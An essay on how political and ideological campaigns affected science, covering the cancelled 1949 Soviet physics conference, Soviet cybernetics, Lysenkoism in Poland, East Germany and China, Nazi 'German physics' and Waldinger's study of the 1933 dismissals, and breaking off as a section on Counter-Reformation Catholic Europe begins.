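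In November 1948 officials at the ministry of higher education drafted a letter asking the party to allow a national conference on idealism in physics. The minister and Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy of Sciences, were to sign it. Vavilov added a line that included the Academy's physicists in the conference. He had good reason to involve them, because Lysenko had won partly by keeping his plans secret from the Academy until it was too late to react. The Secretariat of the party's Central Committee, which handled the committee's daily business, set the conference for 21–26 March 1949.

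The organizing committee held 41 long sessions in three months. The university side attended at least twice as often as its opponents and spoke at least three times as often. It turned a meeting about teaching into a search for idealists. A campaign against "cosmopolitans", most of them Jewish, reached its height with an editorial in *Pravda* in late January, and the committee started looking for cosmopolitans too. By mid-March the committee had reserved a hall for 600 participants, printed the invitations, approved almost all the speeches and drafted a resolution. In the draft it accused Lev Landau and Abram Ioffe of grovelling before the West, Pyotr Kapitsa of cosmopolitanism, and Iakov Frenkel and Moisei Markov of spreading idealist interpretations of physics. It also asked for new editorial boards at the journals, and for more money and graduate students at the universities.

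The conference never opened. Soviet physicists have long explained this with a story about Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic bomb project. In the usual version, Kurchatov warned Lavrenty Beria, who supervised the project for the party leadership, that the conference would disrupt work on the bomb. In the version told by Kurchatov's deputy, Igor Golovin, Beria asked whether physicists should give up relativity and quantum mechanics, and Kurchatov answered that the bomb depended on both. Stalin then supposedly said, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later," and called the conference off.

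No known document confirms any such conversation. The historian Ethan Pollock searched the archives while researching his book *Stalin and the Soviet Science Wars* and found no explicit reason for the cancellation, according to Baxter's 2009 review, *We can always shoot them later*. Baxter still thinks the reason is obvious, since the Soviet Union could not build a bomb without quantum physics.

Kojevnikov found out how the conference was cancelled. On 2 April the minister proposed a new date of 10 May, this time without Vavilov's signature. A week later Dmitry Shepilov, the head of the party's propaganda department, advised the Secretariat to postpone the conference because the organizers had not prepared it properly. He did not suggest a date. The Secretariat agreed to the postponement, and nobody ever set a new date. Kojevnikov suspects that Vavilov quietly arranged this. Vavilov seems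 to have been present on other business, a proposal to make the organizing committee's chairman a full member of the Academy. That promotion may have been part of a bargain.

Kojevnikov also argues that the Kurchatov story is implausible. He says that nobody could tell a Soviet leader that correct philosophy might harm correct physics, and that Kurchatov, who did not test a bomb until August 1949, did not yet have the standing to try. Neither argument is strong, because Kurchatov could have complained that the conference would distract his staff without mentioning philosophy, and the leaders may have needed him most before he had delivered a bomb. Still, the documents show who postponed the conference but not why. The Kurchatov story is based on recollection, and Kojevnikov has only circumstantial evidence for his suspicion about Vavilov.

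A broader version of the story has better support. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues that physicists used the importance of nuclear weapons to fend off ideological attacks throughout the 1940s and 1950s. Soviet leaders certainly knew from Hiroshima and their spies that Western physics worked. Kojevnikov himself observes that the accusers on the committee avoided accusing people working on the bomb. This protection had limits, since the draft resolution named Landau, who did calculations for the bomb project.

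Relativity and quantum mechanics may not have needed the bomb to save them, because on Kojevnikov's reading the resolution would have shifted power from the Academy to the university without banning any theory. Linguistics also counts against the bomb explanation, since it escaped despite having no military value. The followers of Nikolai Marr, who had died in 1934, promoted a revolutionary, anti-Western doctrine of language that could easily have become the Lysenkoism of their field. In June 1950 Stalin joined the debate in *Pravda* against them, and Soviet linguists returned to the ordinary comparative methods used abroad. The bomb probably made attacking physics riskier, but a field with no military value could survive if Stalin happened to take its side.

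Physics had an advantage over agronomy because nobody could fake a nuclear explosion, whereas farm managers could exaggerate a harvest. The American bombs had already provided an independent test of the theories that Maksimov despised.

Physicists suffered some harm. Ioffe gave up the directorship of his Leningrad institute in 1950, while the Academy was quietly reducing the number of Jewish directors. Attacks on Einstein's theories intensified in 1952 and subsided only after Stalin's death. Pechenkin judges that the campaigns of these years did not seriously damage research in physics or chemistry, but encouraged conformism and narrowed what scientists were willing to study. Physicists had kept their laboratories and students, so they had little to rebuild.

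### Cybernetics and the army's computers

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics with a book of that name in 1948. He argued that animals and machines both control themselves through feedback, measuring the result of one action and using it to correct the next. Cyberneticians extended the idea to societies and compared the human brain to a digital computer.

The Soviet campaign against cybernetics began in earnest with a 1952 article in the newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, according to *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. In October 1953 the main philosophical journal printed "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", in which an author signing as "Materialist" answered that it served the American military. The 1954 *Dictionary of Philosophy* called it a "reactionary pseudoscience". Critics accused cyberneticians of reducing life to mechanics, and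 also of the opposite error, idealism, because they treated information as non-material. Few of these critics knew the subject. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* says that one of them, Iaroshevskii, took most of his arguments from an earlier attack by a writer named Agapov. He could hardly have checked them, because libraries had withdrawn Wiener's book on cybernetics after Agapov's article.

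The campaign against cybernetics was loud but shallow. Yuri Zhdanov, who had headed the party's science section, recalled that Stalin never opposed cybernetics. The critics were mostly journalists, philosophers and psychologists condemning an American book, and the Soviet Union had no institute of cybernetics for them to take over.

Meanwhile the state was building computers as fast as it could. In September 1948, a month after the ban on genetics, the Academy founded an institute for computer technology. Two years later its director, Mikhail Lavrent'ev, told his staff that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans and had five years to catch up. *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) shows how far military demand drove the work. In December 1951 a group of 12 designers and 15 technicians in Kiev completed the first working stored-program computer in continental Europe.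 Moscow mathematicians who supported the design of nuclear weapons and missiles soon made long trips to Kiev to use it. Two larger machines followed in 1953 and 1955, and were also used mainly for military work.

Soviet computer specialists avoided trouble by separating computers from the philosophy of cybernetics. They called their subject "machine mathematics", presented it as politically neutral, and did not contest the attacks on cybernetics. The critics accepted this distinction, condemning Wiener while praising the computer as a real technical achievement that would free people from tedious calculation. The arrangement protected the engineers but narrowed their work. They confined computers largely to mathematical physics and gave up using them to model living things or societies, where cybernetics had most to offer. Military secrecy and demand left little room for civilian uses in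 any case.

The rehabilitation of cybernetics began within months of Stalin's death. Cosmonaut's *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022) recounts that from mid-1953 to 1955 the army computer specialist Anatoly Kitov and the mathematician Aleksei Liapunov, who also gave geneticists a private place to meet, lectured on the subject at leading research institutes. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum describes Kitov speaking in uniform to a packed hall at Moscow University, where few people would have dared to contradict an army officer, and credits this first talk with settling the matter. One lecture cannot have done that much, but the uniform probably helped, because it suggested that the army wanted cybernetics, and critics had mainly charged that cybernetics served the enemy's army. In 1955 the editors of the philosophical dictionary dropped the hostile entry from a reprint, and a Russian translation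 of Wiener's book appeared in 1958.

Cybernetics recovered about three years after the campaign against it began, and two years after Stalin's death. Geneticists benefited from the same thaw and had some of the same supporters, but they waited ten years longer. The critics of cybernetics had written articles and could stop without losing anything. Lysenko and his followers would have lost institutes, professorships and journals by admitting their mistake, and Khrushchev backed them. Computer specialists had also never stopped working, so the rehabilitation mainly restored the name "cybernetics" and a range of permitted subjects.

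### Poland, 1949–1958

Polish officials first presented Lysenko's doctrine at a large conference of biologists in Warsaw on 30 March 1949, according to *Lysenkoist propaganda in Trybuna Ludu*. De Jong-Lambert writes in *Szczepan Pieniążek, Edmund Malinowski, and Lysenkoism in Poland* that it remained the official theory of evolution until 1956. Pieniążek, one of its foremost Polish supporters, directed an institute. Schools stopped teaching genetics. In *Was Mendelian Genetics Taught During the Lysenkoist Period in Poland?*, Piotr Köhler found no trace of it in the textbooks, a teachers' manual or the memories of people who had been in the schools.

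Wacław Gajewski, a botanist who had taken his doctorate in Warsaw in 1937, was one of the few Polish biologists who openly opposed Lysenko's doctrine. The authorities barred him from any contact with students but let him continue his research on the chromosomes and heredity of avens, wild flowers related to the rose. He published a monograph on them in 1957. His colleagues probably gave him some protection, since he joined the Polish Academy of Arts and Sciences in 1950, when his opposition was already known. In the Soviet Union, Joseph Rapoport also refused to submit and spent years outside science.

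Polish scientists grew bolder in 1955, and at a general session in 1956 members of the Polish Academy of Sciences criticized their leaders, partly for promoting Lysenko. The whole presidium resigned. Przystanek Historia's *Polscy biolodzy w czasach łysenkizmu* adds that Gajewski then urged a special meeting of biologists to return to research based on facts. He became a lecturer at Warsaw University the same year. Lysenko's doctrine had been official for seven years. In 1958, two years after it fell, the university opened the country's first department of genetics under Gajewski's leadership.

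Köhler concludes in *An Outline of Short History of Lysenkoism in Poland* that most Polish scientists had never accepted the doctrine and dropped it in public as soon as they safely could. This claim needs some caution, because after 1956 everyone had a reason to say they had never believed. But the speed of the change supports it, since real converts would have needed longer to change their minds than people who had been hiding their views and only had to learn that dissent was safe. Polish scientists learned this nine years before Lysenko lost his institute, in the political crisis of 1956, which brought Władysław Gomułka to power and loosened Moscow's hold on Poland.

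### Hans Stubbe in East Germany

The East German state never gave Lysenko's doctrine the monopoly it had in the Soviet Union, and the plant geneticist Hans Stubbe was a major reason. Stubbe had lost his post at a plant-breeding institute in 1936, under the Nazis, for political reasons. An influential colleague, Fritz von Wettstein, later had to fight hard to make him director of a new institute for cultivated plants (Wobus 2015). After the war the institute was based in Gatersleben, in what became East Germany. Stubbe also became president of the country's academy of agricultural sciences, the equivalent of Lysenko's post in Moscow, and, according to Gudermann's *Natur nach Maß*, one of East Germany's most decorated scientists.

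Stubbe used this position to test the doctrine. Lysenko taught that grafting a shoot of one variety onto the stem of another can change the heredity of both, so that their seeds grow into hybrids. In the early 1950s Stubbe and his student Helmut Böhme grafted together tomato plants that differed in easily visible inherited traits. The plants' offspring showed no sign of the graft partner's traits. Soviet farms had not provided an independent test like this one, in which Lysenko's followers controlled neither the plants nor the publication.

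Lysenko did have supporters in East Germany. The ministry of higher education favoured them, and the ruling party ordered some of its members to promote the doctrine. Other supporters hoped to advance their careers or sincerely believed that organisms inherit acquired traits. *A Dream of Becoming Something Different* (Polianski, 2009) connects the doctrine's appeal to an older conflict between a left-wing biology of emancipation and a nationalist biology of race. Soviet propaganda described Western genetics as a continuation of Nazi eugenics. This was a serious accusation in Germany, but it would have been awkward to make against Stubbe, whom the Nazis had removed from his post.

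Genetics research continued at Gatersleben, but one institute could not provide teaching for the whole country. East German schools taught Soviet biology, and the doctrine survived longer there than in Poland. When biologists at the University of Rostock looked for a lecturer who could cover both genetics and microbiology, they could think of only eight suitable geneticists in East Germany, including Stubbe and three of his students. Since the state never banned genetics, no single date marks its recovery. Research hardly needed to recover, but the shortage of teachers outlasted the dispute.

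### China and the Qingdao symposium

The American geneticist Jim Crow recalled in the South China Morning Post's *Catching genetic fast track* that Chinese geneticists followed the Western pattern before 1950. Their best-known figure was Tan Jiazhen (C. C. Tan), who had studied the inheritance of colour patterns in ladybirds at the California Institute of Technology. According to Lei Fu's *Chia-Chen Tan and genetics in modern China*, Tan had learned genetics from Li Ruqi, the first Chinese student to take a doctorate with a famous American geneticist. The field therefore depended on a few people trained abroad. After the Communist victory, the new government adopted Lysenko's doctrine along with much else from the Soviet Union, and from about 1950 it excluded these people from teaching and research policy.

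In August 1956 geneticists and followers of Lysenko met for a symposium in the coastal city of Qingdao. *The influence of Lysenkoism on China's genetics* (Long, 1993) reports that Mao Zedong prompted the meeting. Lu Dingyi, who headed the party's propaganda department, managed the change of policy. The party lifted its ban on Western genetics and ended the monopoly of Lysenko's doctrine. It also decided to let scientists settle scientific disputes themselves, without imposing an orthodoxy on them. On paper, this went further than anything Soviet geneticists obtained in 1965, because it addressed how the error had come about as well as the error itself.

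Chinese genetics had largely recovered by the mid-1960s, nearly ten years after the symposium, with Tan as its leader. Lysenko's followers kept their own place in the meantime, and in 1959 one of them was still publishing a survey of the doctrine's achievements in China.

The Qingdao meeting had restored genetics in China, but it gave scientists no means of holding the party to its promise not to interfere. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966–1976, Tan published almost nothing and lost nearly all contact with colleagues abroad. He could not travel until 1978. When he returned to his genetic research on ladybirds in 1979, he was about 70, and molecular biologists elsewhere had transformed the field. This second interruption had nothing to do with Lysenko, and it did at least as much harm as the first.

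### Causes and confounding factors

Party philosophers had charges ready against genetics, quantum mechanics and cybernetics, so their ideology can't explain why only the geneticists lost their posts and laboratories on a large scale. Military usefulness explains more, but not why linguistics escaped. It seems just as important that Lysenko had followers ready to fill the posts his opponents lost, and that they taught a different subject. The university physicists also wanted their rivals' posts, but most of them would have taught much the same physics.

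The foreign cases suggest that the doctrine itself did not determine how much damage it did. Polish and East German geneticists went on with their research, and their field recovered quickly wherever they could also train students. The authorities banned Gajewski from teaching but not from research. Two years after they lifted the ban, he had a department, which he could hardly have built so soon if he had left science during the ban.

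This is hard to prove because Poland was exposed to the doctrine for less time than the Soviet Union. A Polish biology student could start school before the doctrine arrived and finish a degree after it had gone. Soviet universities taught it for sixteen years, long enough for people who had learned nothing else to become teachers. Poland might have recovered quickly even without Gajewski, because the episode was short. China counts somewhat against this explanation, since its ban lasted about as long as Poland's but its recovery took several times longer. However, the two recoveries are measured differently, since Poland's date marks the opening of one department and China's marks the restoration of the whole field, a larger achievement.

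The countries also differed in their dependence on Moscow. Polish and Chinese leaders had imported the doctrine as part of an alliance, and in 1956, when both wanted more independence, they could drop it as a foreign mistake. Khrushchev had no such excuse, and he had tied his own farm policy to Lysenko. The recoveries cannot be treated as independent cases, because criticism of Lysenko by Soviet and East German biologists helped persuade the Chinese party to reconsider.

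The size of the field before Lysenko's doctrine took hold may matter most. Soviet genetics had been among the strongest in the world, while Poland had no genetics department. A small field needs fewer people to restore it, and it can return to its earlier level while remaining far weaker than genetics in Leningrad had been under Vavilov. It also depends far more on the survival of individuals. Gajewski was 45 when he could teach again and went on to direct a national institute of biochemistry and biophysics until he was 70, whereas Nikolai Vavilov died in prison at 55.

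## German science under the Nazis: a doctrine that failed and a loss that lasted

In Soviet genetics the party imposed a false doctrine and removed the doctrine's opponents in the same weeks, so it is hard to tell which did more of the lasting harm. In Nazi Germany the two events were largely separate. A small group of physicists campaigned for "German physics", also called "Aryan physics", and tried to drive relativity and quantum theory out of the universities, but they had lost by the early 1940s. From 1933, the state dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics, whatever theories they held, and the departments that lost them were still publishing less in 1980.

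### The campaign for "German physics"

Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who led the campaign, were experimental physicists with Nobel Prizes, Lenard for his work on cathode rays and Stark for discovering how an electric field changes the light that atoms emit. According to Ball's *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"*, neither could follow the mathematics of the new physics, and each believed that Albert Einstein had stolen his ideas. In the 1920s Lenard began to teach that Jews spun webs of abstract theory while "Aryans" preferred honest experiment. Stark wrote in 1934 that science "is conditioned by the spiritual and characterological endowments of its practitioners". Experiments that confirmed relativity could not answer this objection, which was to the kind of person who had thought of the theory.

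The two men had praised Hitler in print in 1924, and in 1933 the Nazi government rewarded Stark with the presidency of the national standards laboratory. A year later he also became president of the German Research Foundation, the main source of research money, and promptly withdrew its funds for theoretical physics. He also wanted control of the physics journals, university appointments and the German Physical Society.

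At the German Physical Society's meeting in Würzburg in September 1933, its outgoing chairman, Max von Laue, compared the campaign against relativity to the Catholic Church's condemnation of Galileo. Nobody punished him for the speech. The society passed over Stark and chose an industrial physicist as its next president. *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism* (Hoffmann and Walker, 2004) gives Laue some of the credit for Stark's defeat, but notes that Stark was already making powerful enemies among leading Nazis. Ball suspects that this infighting mattered more.

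Stark also had little support among physicists. In 1934 he asked the other eleven Nobel laureates in Germany to sign a declaration praising Hitler, and none did. In 1936 Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, and two experimental physicists asked 75 physics professors to sign a letter demanding an end to the attacks on theoretical physics for the sake of Germany's reputation abroad. Nearly all of the professors signed. That November Stark had to resign from the research foundation after wasting its money on a scheme to extract gold from the moors of southern Germany. Theoretical physicists then got their funding back.

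### Heisenberg and the Munich chair

Stark's last major attack was over Arnold Sommerfeld's professorship in Munich. Sommerfeld, who had built a leading school of theoretical physics there, was due to retire in 1935 and wanted Heisenberg to succeed him. Heisenberg was offered the post in March 1937 and accepted, but he put off the move until August, which gave Stark time to intervene. In July the SS newspaper, *Das Schwarze Korps*, attacked Heisenberg, Sommerfeld and Max Planck as "White Jews", by which it meant non-Jews who carried the Jewish spirit. It called Heisenberg the "Ossietzky of physics", after a pacifist whom the Nazis had held in a concentration camp.

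Heisenberg appealed to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and threatened to emigrate unless Himmler cleared him. His mother, who knew Himmler's mother, also appealed on his behalf. The SS and the Gestapo bugged his house, planted spies in his classes and questioned him several times. Himmler had their report by the spring of 1938. It described Heisenberg as an apolitical patriot whose work was becoming more "Aryan". On 12 July Ludwig Prandtl, Germany's leading expert on aerodynamics, wrote to Himmler in support of Heisenberg, and nine days later Himmler banned further attacks on him. Himmler told the head of the Gestapo that "we cannot afford to lose this man or have him killed", since Heisenberg was young enough to train the next generation.

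Himmler still did not accept quantum mechanics. He hoped Heisenberg might help the SS with its "cosmic ice" theory, which held that the universe consists mainly of ice. He also advised Heisenberg to separate scientific results from the politics of the people who found them. Heisenberg took this as advice to keep his distance from Einstein, and he followed it.

Stark's allies still won the chair. In 1939 it went to Wilhelm Müller, an aerodynamicist who had written a tract called *Jewry and Science*. He taught only classical physics and stayed until 1945, so Munich's students went without training in modern theory just as the doctrine was losing influence elsewhere.

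### The Munich debate and the end of the campaign

In November 1940 Wolfgang Finkelnburg, a physicist and party member, brought supporters of both sides together in Munich. They agreed in writing that theoretical physics and its mathematics were a necessary part of physics, and that the tested results of special relativity were established knowledge. They accepted quantum mechanics as the available means of describing atoms. In return, the defenders of modern physics made two concessions that did not hinder their research. They agreed that relativity did not support any relativist view of the world, and that physicists should look for a deeper understanding of atoms than the quantum formalism gave.

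Carl Ramsauer, an industrial physicist who chaired the German Physical Society, picked Finkelnburg as his deputy because Finkelnburg had worked to support theoretical physics. In 1942 Ramsauer sent the education minister a memorandum that he really meant for the armed forces and the armaments ministry. He warned that Germany had lost its lead in physics to the United States, and blamed poor funding, the neglect of theory, appointments that ignored performance and the fading appeal of an academic career. He did not list the dismissals as a cause. He even called the struggle against "the Jew Einstein" justified, and complained only that people had extended it to all of modern theory.

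The physicists eventually saved the theory of relativity by dissociating it from Einstein. In an article published in 1943, Heisenberg wrote that relativity would have emerged without Einstein, just as America would have been discovered without Columbus. *Compromising with Hitler* (2024) describes this rewriting of history as arguably Heisenberg's greatest compromise with Nazism.

The campaign for the doctrine was already failing before the war, so military need, the obvious explanation here as for the survival of Soviet physics, does not fit the dates well. Stark lost the research foundation in 1936, and Himmler protected Heisenberg in July 1938, months before chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission. The war then helped Ramsauer end the campaign. Stark's choice of patrons matters more for the early years. The education minister, Bernhard Rust, distrusted him for siding with Rust's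 rivals in the party, whereas Lysenko had the support of Stalin, whose opinion was decisive. Lenard and Stark also had too few followers to staff the country's physics institutes. Unlike Lysenko, who promised grain, they had little to offer their government. They promised to rid physics of Jewish influence, but the state had already dismissed the Jewish physicists without their help.

### The dismissals of 1933

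On 7 April 1933, just over two months after coming to power, the Nazi government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. It applied to professors, who were civil servants in Germany. The law removed anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent, as well as Communists and others whom officials called politically unreliable. It spared some people at first, including those in post since 1914, but the citizenship laws of 1935 ended these exemptions. The dismissals spread to Austrian universities in 1938, after Germany annexed the country.

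Estimates of the total vary with who counts as an academic. Supyan's *Serving a Criminal Regime* gives about 20 percent for all German academics in one place and an average of 14.3 percent in another. Ball's *Einstein and Nazi physics* (2020) reports that about a quarter of German physicists were officially "non-Aryan" in 1933. The economist Fabian Waldinger has the most careful count for the sciences, because it rests on lists of named people. The figures below come from his *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2012). They cover Germany and Austria and compare the dismissed scientists' numbers with their share of the work published before 1933.

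| Field | Share of scientists dismissed, 1933–1940 | Their share of papers in top journals | Their share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64.0% |
| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

Eleven of the people dismissed had won a Nobel Prize or later would. The citation shares partly reflect hindsight, since they include citations made many decades after 1933, but the shares of papers also show that the dismissed staff were above average as a group.

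Few colleagues objected. Paul Rosbaud, who edited a scientific journal, remembered a distinguished member of Göttingen University promising that the faculty would "rise like one man" if the government expelled its best scientists. The next day's newspapers reported the dismissals, but the faculty held no such protest. Three years later, when it was much safer to defend theoretical physics than the people who had created it, nearly all the physics professors Heisenberg approached were willing to sign a letter supporting the field.

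### People compared with buildings

The bombing of German cities between 1942 and 1945 damaged many of the same universities, which let Waldinger compare the loss of scientists with the loss of laboratories. The study covers 5,716 scientists in all 105 physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at the 35 German and Austrian universities that existed in 1926 and were still in one of those countries after the war. Waldinger used a directory of German scholars to identify each department's staff in 1926, 1931, 1940, 1950, 1961, 1970 and 1980. He measured each department's output at each date by counting the papers its members published in leading journals over five years, with and without weighting by citations. For bomb damage, he used the reports that departments had written to obtain money and materials for rebuilding.

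The analysis asks whether departments that lost more scientists, or more of their buildings, fell behind the others. In simplified form, for department *d* in year *t*:

output(*d*, *t*) = department effect + year effect + *a*(*t*) × dismissals(*d*) + *b*(*t*) × destruction(*d*) + error

The department effect accounts for constant differences between departments, such as Göttingen's long-standing advantage over most others. The year effect accounts for changes common to all departments, such as the war. The remaining terms are *a*(*t*), the gap in year *t* for each scientist dismissed, and *b*(*t*), the gap for each percent of buildings destroyed. Both have a separate value at each date, so they show how long a gap lasted. Waldinger measures output in standard deviations, the usual unit for differences between departments in a field.

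*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016), the published version, reports that losing 10 percent of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the reduction persisted in 1980, almost fifty years after most of the dismissals. Losing 10 percent of its buildings cut output by 0.05 standard deviations. Bombed departments had caught up by 1961, and in 1970 they were doing slightly better than the rest, perhaps because they had newer laboratories, though the difference is statistically weak.

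### Does the comparison show cause and effect?

Researchers usually cannot tell whether good scientists make a department productive or a productive department attracts good scientists. The dismissals help separate the two because the government chose whom to remove by ancestry and politics, without regard to how a department was doing. Losses also differed widely between departments of the same university. Heidelberg lost 60 percent of its mathematicians, almost 10 percent of its chemists and none of its physicists, so a general decline of the university or the town cannot explain the pattern. The departments that lost people were not already falling behind before 1933. Waldinger's result also holds when he allows for the occupation zones, leaves out the East German and Austrian universities, or adjusts for the Jewish share of each city's population.

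The bombs fell at random. No Allied directive listed a university as a target, and in 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers came within five miles of their targets. A raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart that October also hit 25 other cities.

The dismissals were less random than the bombing, because a department could lose Jewish scientists only if it had been willing to hire them. Lenard had dominated physics at Heidelberg for decades, which may be why the department had nobody to dismiss under the law. The departments that lost most had probably hired most on merit. The department effect removes any constant advantage this gave them, but not one that would have shrunk after 1933 for other reasons, though there is no sign of this in the earlier figures.

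The bombing estimate has its own weakness, because the departments that were later bombed had been gaining on the others between 1931 and 1940, and some of their quick recovery may have been that older trend resuming. The study also measures only how far damaged departments fell behind undamaged ones, so it misses any harm the dismissals did to all German science, for instance by putting off talented students everywhere. It exaggerates the loss to the country if good people simply moved from damaged departments to undamaged ones. And it covers three fields, measured by papers in leading journals, so it shows little about teaching or about subjects where scholars mainly write books.

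None of these problems seems large enough to reverse the ranking. Waldinger estimates that the affected departments lost 9,576 papers in leading journals by 1980 because of the dismissals, about a third of their output. He puts the loss from bombing at 1,028 papers, or 5.7 percent. These totals are rougher than the comparison because they extend estimates for a handful of dates across several decades.

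### Why the loss lasted

The dismissed scientists produced 1,181 papers in leading journals, about an eighth of what their old departments lost. The people who worked in those departments afterwards must account for the rest of the loss.

The gap lasted mainly because departments that had lost their best scientists hired weaker ones from then on. Losing someone in the top 5 percent of the field lowered a department's long-run output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for losing a scientist of any quality. Outstanding scientists attract others and usually have a large say in whom a department appoints. Once they had gone, the weaker scientists hired after them helped choose later appointees. Departments staying small explains only part of the gap, and the number of scientists at German and Austrian universities grew enormously after the war. The colleagues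 who stayed probably did not become less productive because of the losses, since earlier work by Waldinger found little sign of such an effect.

Nazi hiring rules made matters worse for a time. From 1935 every candidate for a teaching post or assistantship had to pass a check of ancestry and political loyalty, and Supyan reports a shortage of qualified young researchers by 1937. But these rules applied to every department and ended in 1945, so they cannot explain why the departments that lost people in the 1930s were still behind the others in 1980. By then nearly everyone the Nazis had appointed had retired, so the damage had continued among researchers who had no part in causing it.

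The best-known loss was in mathematics at Göttingen. Göttingen and Berlin were the leading German universities of the 1920s, and Göttingen drew mathematicians and physicists from around the world. In 1933 and the following months, its mathematics department lost roughly ten people, more than half its staff. Among them were Richard Courant, who ran the mathematical institute, and Emmy Noether, one of the founders of modern algebra. Edmund Landau was exempt from the law because of his long service, but he retired after Nazi students boycotted his lectures in November 1933. Hermann Weyl, whose wife was of Jewish descent, resigned and went to Princeton.

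Waldinger estimates that each scientist lost reduced a department's long-run output by 0.17 to 0.28 standard deviations. For ten people, that adds up to between 1.7 and 2.8 standard deviations, enough to turn one of the best departments in the field into an ordinary one. This total is only a rough guide, because the estimate comes mostly from departments that lost far fewer people, and because the total counts Noether as an average mathematician.

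Göttingen's later appointments were uneven. Landau's chair went to Erhard Tornier, a committed Nazi with a modest record, who left for Berlin within about two years. But Helmut Hasse, who took over the institute in 1934, was one of the best number theorists in Germany, and in 1938 the department hired Carl Ludwig Siegel, who was at least as good. Siegel fled to the United States in 1940. Göttingen could still attract an excellent mathematician now and then, but it could not rebuild a group large and strong enough to draw the best students and keep its top people, and it never regained its old position.

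By contrast, removing the doctrine of "German physics" took little more than removing a few appointees like Müller. Physicists elsewhere had gone on using relativity and quantum theory, the textbooks existed, and nearly all German physicists had accepted the theories throughout. A department that had lost its best people was harder to restore, because it needed others of the same quality who were willing to come, and a new government or building could not supply them.

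The war in Ukraine may provide another test of this difference. Ganguli and Waldinger's *War and Science in Ukraine* reports that bombardment and fighting had damaged 22 percent of the country's top universities, and that about 5 percent of its most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. If the German pattern holds, the loss of scientists is more worrying than the damage to universities. But Ukraine did not expel these scientists, and many may return, whereas few of the scientists Germany expelled did.

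### What the rest of the world kept

Other countries gained part of what Germany lost. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and a majority of them found university posts, chiefly in the United States, Britain, Turkey, Palestine and Switzerland. The biochemist Hans Krebs, whom Freiburg ordered out of his laboratory without warning, went to Cambridge and won a Nobel Prize twenty years later. Courant built a new mathematical institute in New York. Most of the 1,181 papers by dismissed scientists were therefore not lost to science. Some of the other missing papers were probably not lost either, because a gifted student who would once have gone to Göttingen could go to Princeton instead.

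Other losses were not offset in this way. Most of the few dismissed scientists who stayed in Germany died in concentration camps or killed themselves. A 1933 law limited "non-Aryans" to 1.5 percent of new students, and the number of Jewish students at Heidelberg fell from 180 at the start of that year to five in 1937. Some of the students who were shut out would have become scientists, but counts of dismissals omit them because they never held a post. Waldinger's data cover only Germany and Austria, so they cannot give a worldwide total. Science as a whole probably lost much less than Germany did, but only because other countries had jobs to offer and mostly let the refugees in.

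The communities abroad preserved the knowledge, but it did not return to Göttingen. By 1945 the émigrés had posts, students and families elsewhere, and their former colleagues were slow to ask them back. The German Physical Society invited some prominent members to rejoin and gave its highest medal to Max Born in 1948, but Hoffmann and Walker note that it took several years to apologize to those it had excluded as a group. Einstein never rejoined. The society's officials described its years under Hitler as a struggle against "Aryan physics", and Ramsauer republished his 1942 memorandum without its anti-Jewish passages and did not mention the cuts. The failed doctrine was now useful to the officials because they could say they had defended relativity against it and leave out the colleagues they had not defended.

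## Science in Catholic Europe after the Reformation

After the Protestant Reformation, church courts and book bans controlled learning in parts of Catholic Europe for almost three centuries, far longer than the twelve years of Nazi rule. In the early 1500s Italy had an exceptional number of well-known scientists, and Spain had about as many for its size as Britain and the Netherlands. By 1700 both had fallen far behind. Nineteenth-century historians blamed the Counter-Reformation, the Catholic Church's campaign to stop Protestantism. Most historians of science now doubt or reject that explanation, and over the past decade economists have tested it by counting scientists, careers and books.

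### How the controls worked

Pope Paul III founded the Roman Inquisition in July 1542, after talks with Protestant leaders had failed. Six cardinals led it from Rome, and local tribunals answered to them. Its inquisitors were trained, full-time officials with authority over everyone, whereas medieval inquisitors had mostly been clergymen with many other duties. The new inquisitors needed the local ruler's consent outside the Pope's territory, and Venice made them share power. By 1600 they were active in almost every Italian state.

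An Inquisition case usually began with a report from a neighbour or a confessor. Dewitte, Drago and colleagues (2022), in *Science under Inquisition*, explain that inquisitors first tried to persuade the accused to give up their error, as they did with Galileo. Sentences ranged from public recantation to prison and exile, and death was the exception. A papal bull of the 1510s had already forbidden philosophers to teach as true anything that theologians considered false. Nobody could predict what theologians would object to, so the rule put much natural science at risk.

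The Church issued its first Index of banned books in 1559 and set up a permanent office for it in 1571. Between 1554 and 1558, Spain's royal Council of Castile took central control of printing licences. The authorities also granted some readers licences to own prohibited works.

The Spanish Inquisition began in 1478 as a hunt for converts from Judaism who secretly kept their old faith, and for fifty years people of Jewish descent made up at least 90 percent of its victims. In 1557–1558, officials discovered groups of Protestants in Spain that included senior figures in church and state. Within two years the government made owning a banned book punishable by death and barred Castilians from studying at all but a few foreign universities. Fourteen people died at the stake in Valladolid, and trials rose above 1,000 a year.

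Scholars who never faced an inquisitor still had reason to choose safe subjects. The Church had fitted Aristotle's physics, Galen's medicine and Ptolemy's astronomy into its teaching, so scholars could safely rely on them but took a risk if they defended atomism, new medical theories or a moving Earth. Keeping to permitted books did not guarantee safety. In *The Counter-Reformation, Science, and Long-Term Growth*, Cabello (2024) found that most of the scientific books in a sample confiscated by Spanish inquisitors were not on the Index then in force. Even René Descartes, beyond the Inquisition's reach in the Dutch Republic, nearly burned his papers when he heard of Galileo's conviction in 1633.

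### Scientists per head in Catholic and Protestant cities

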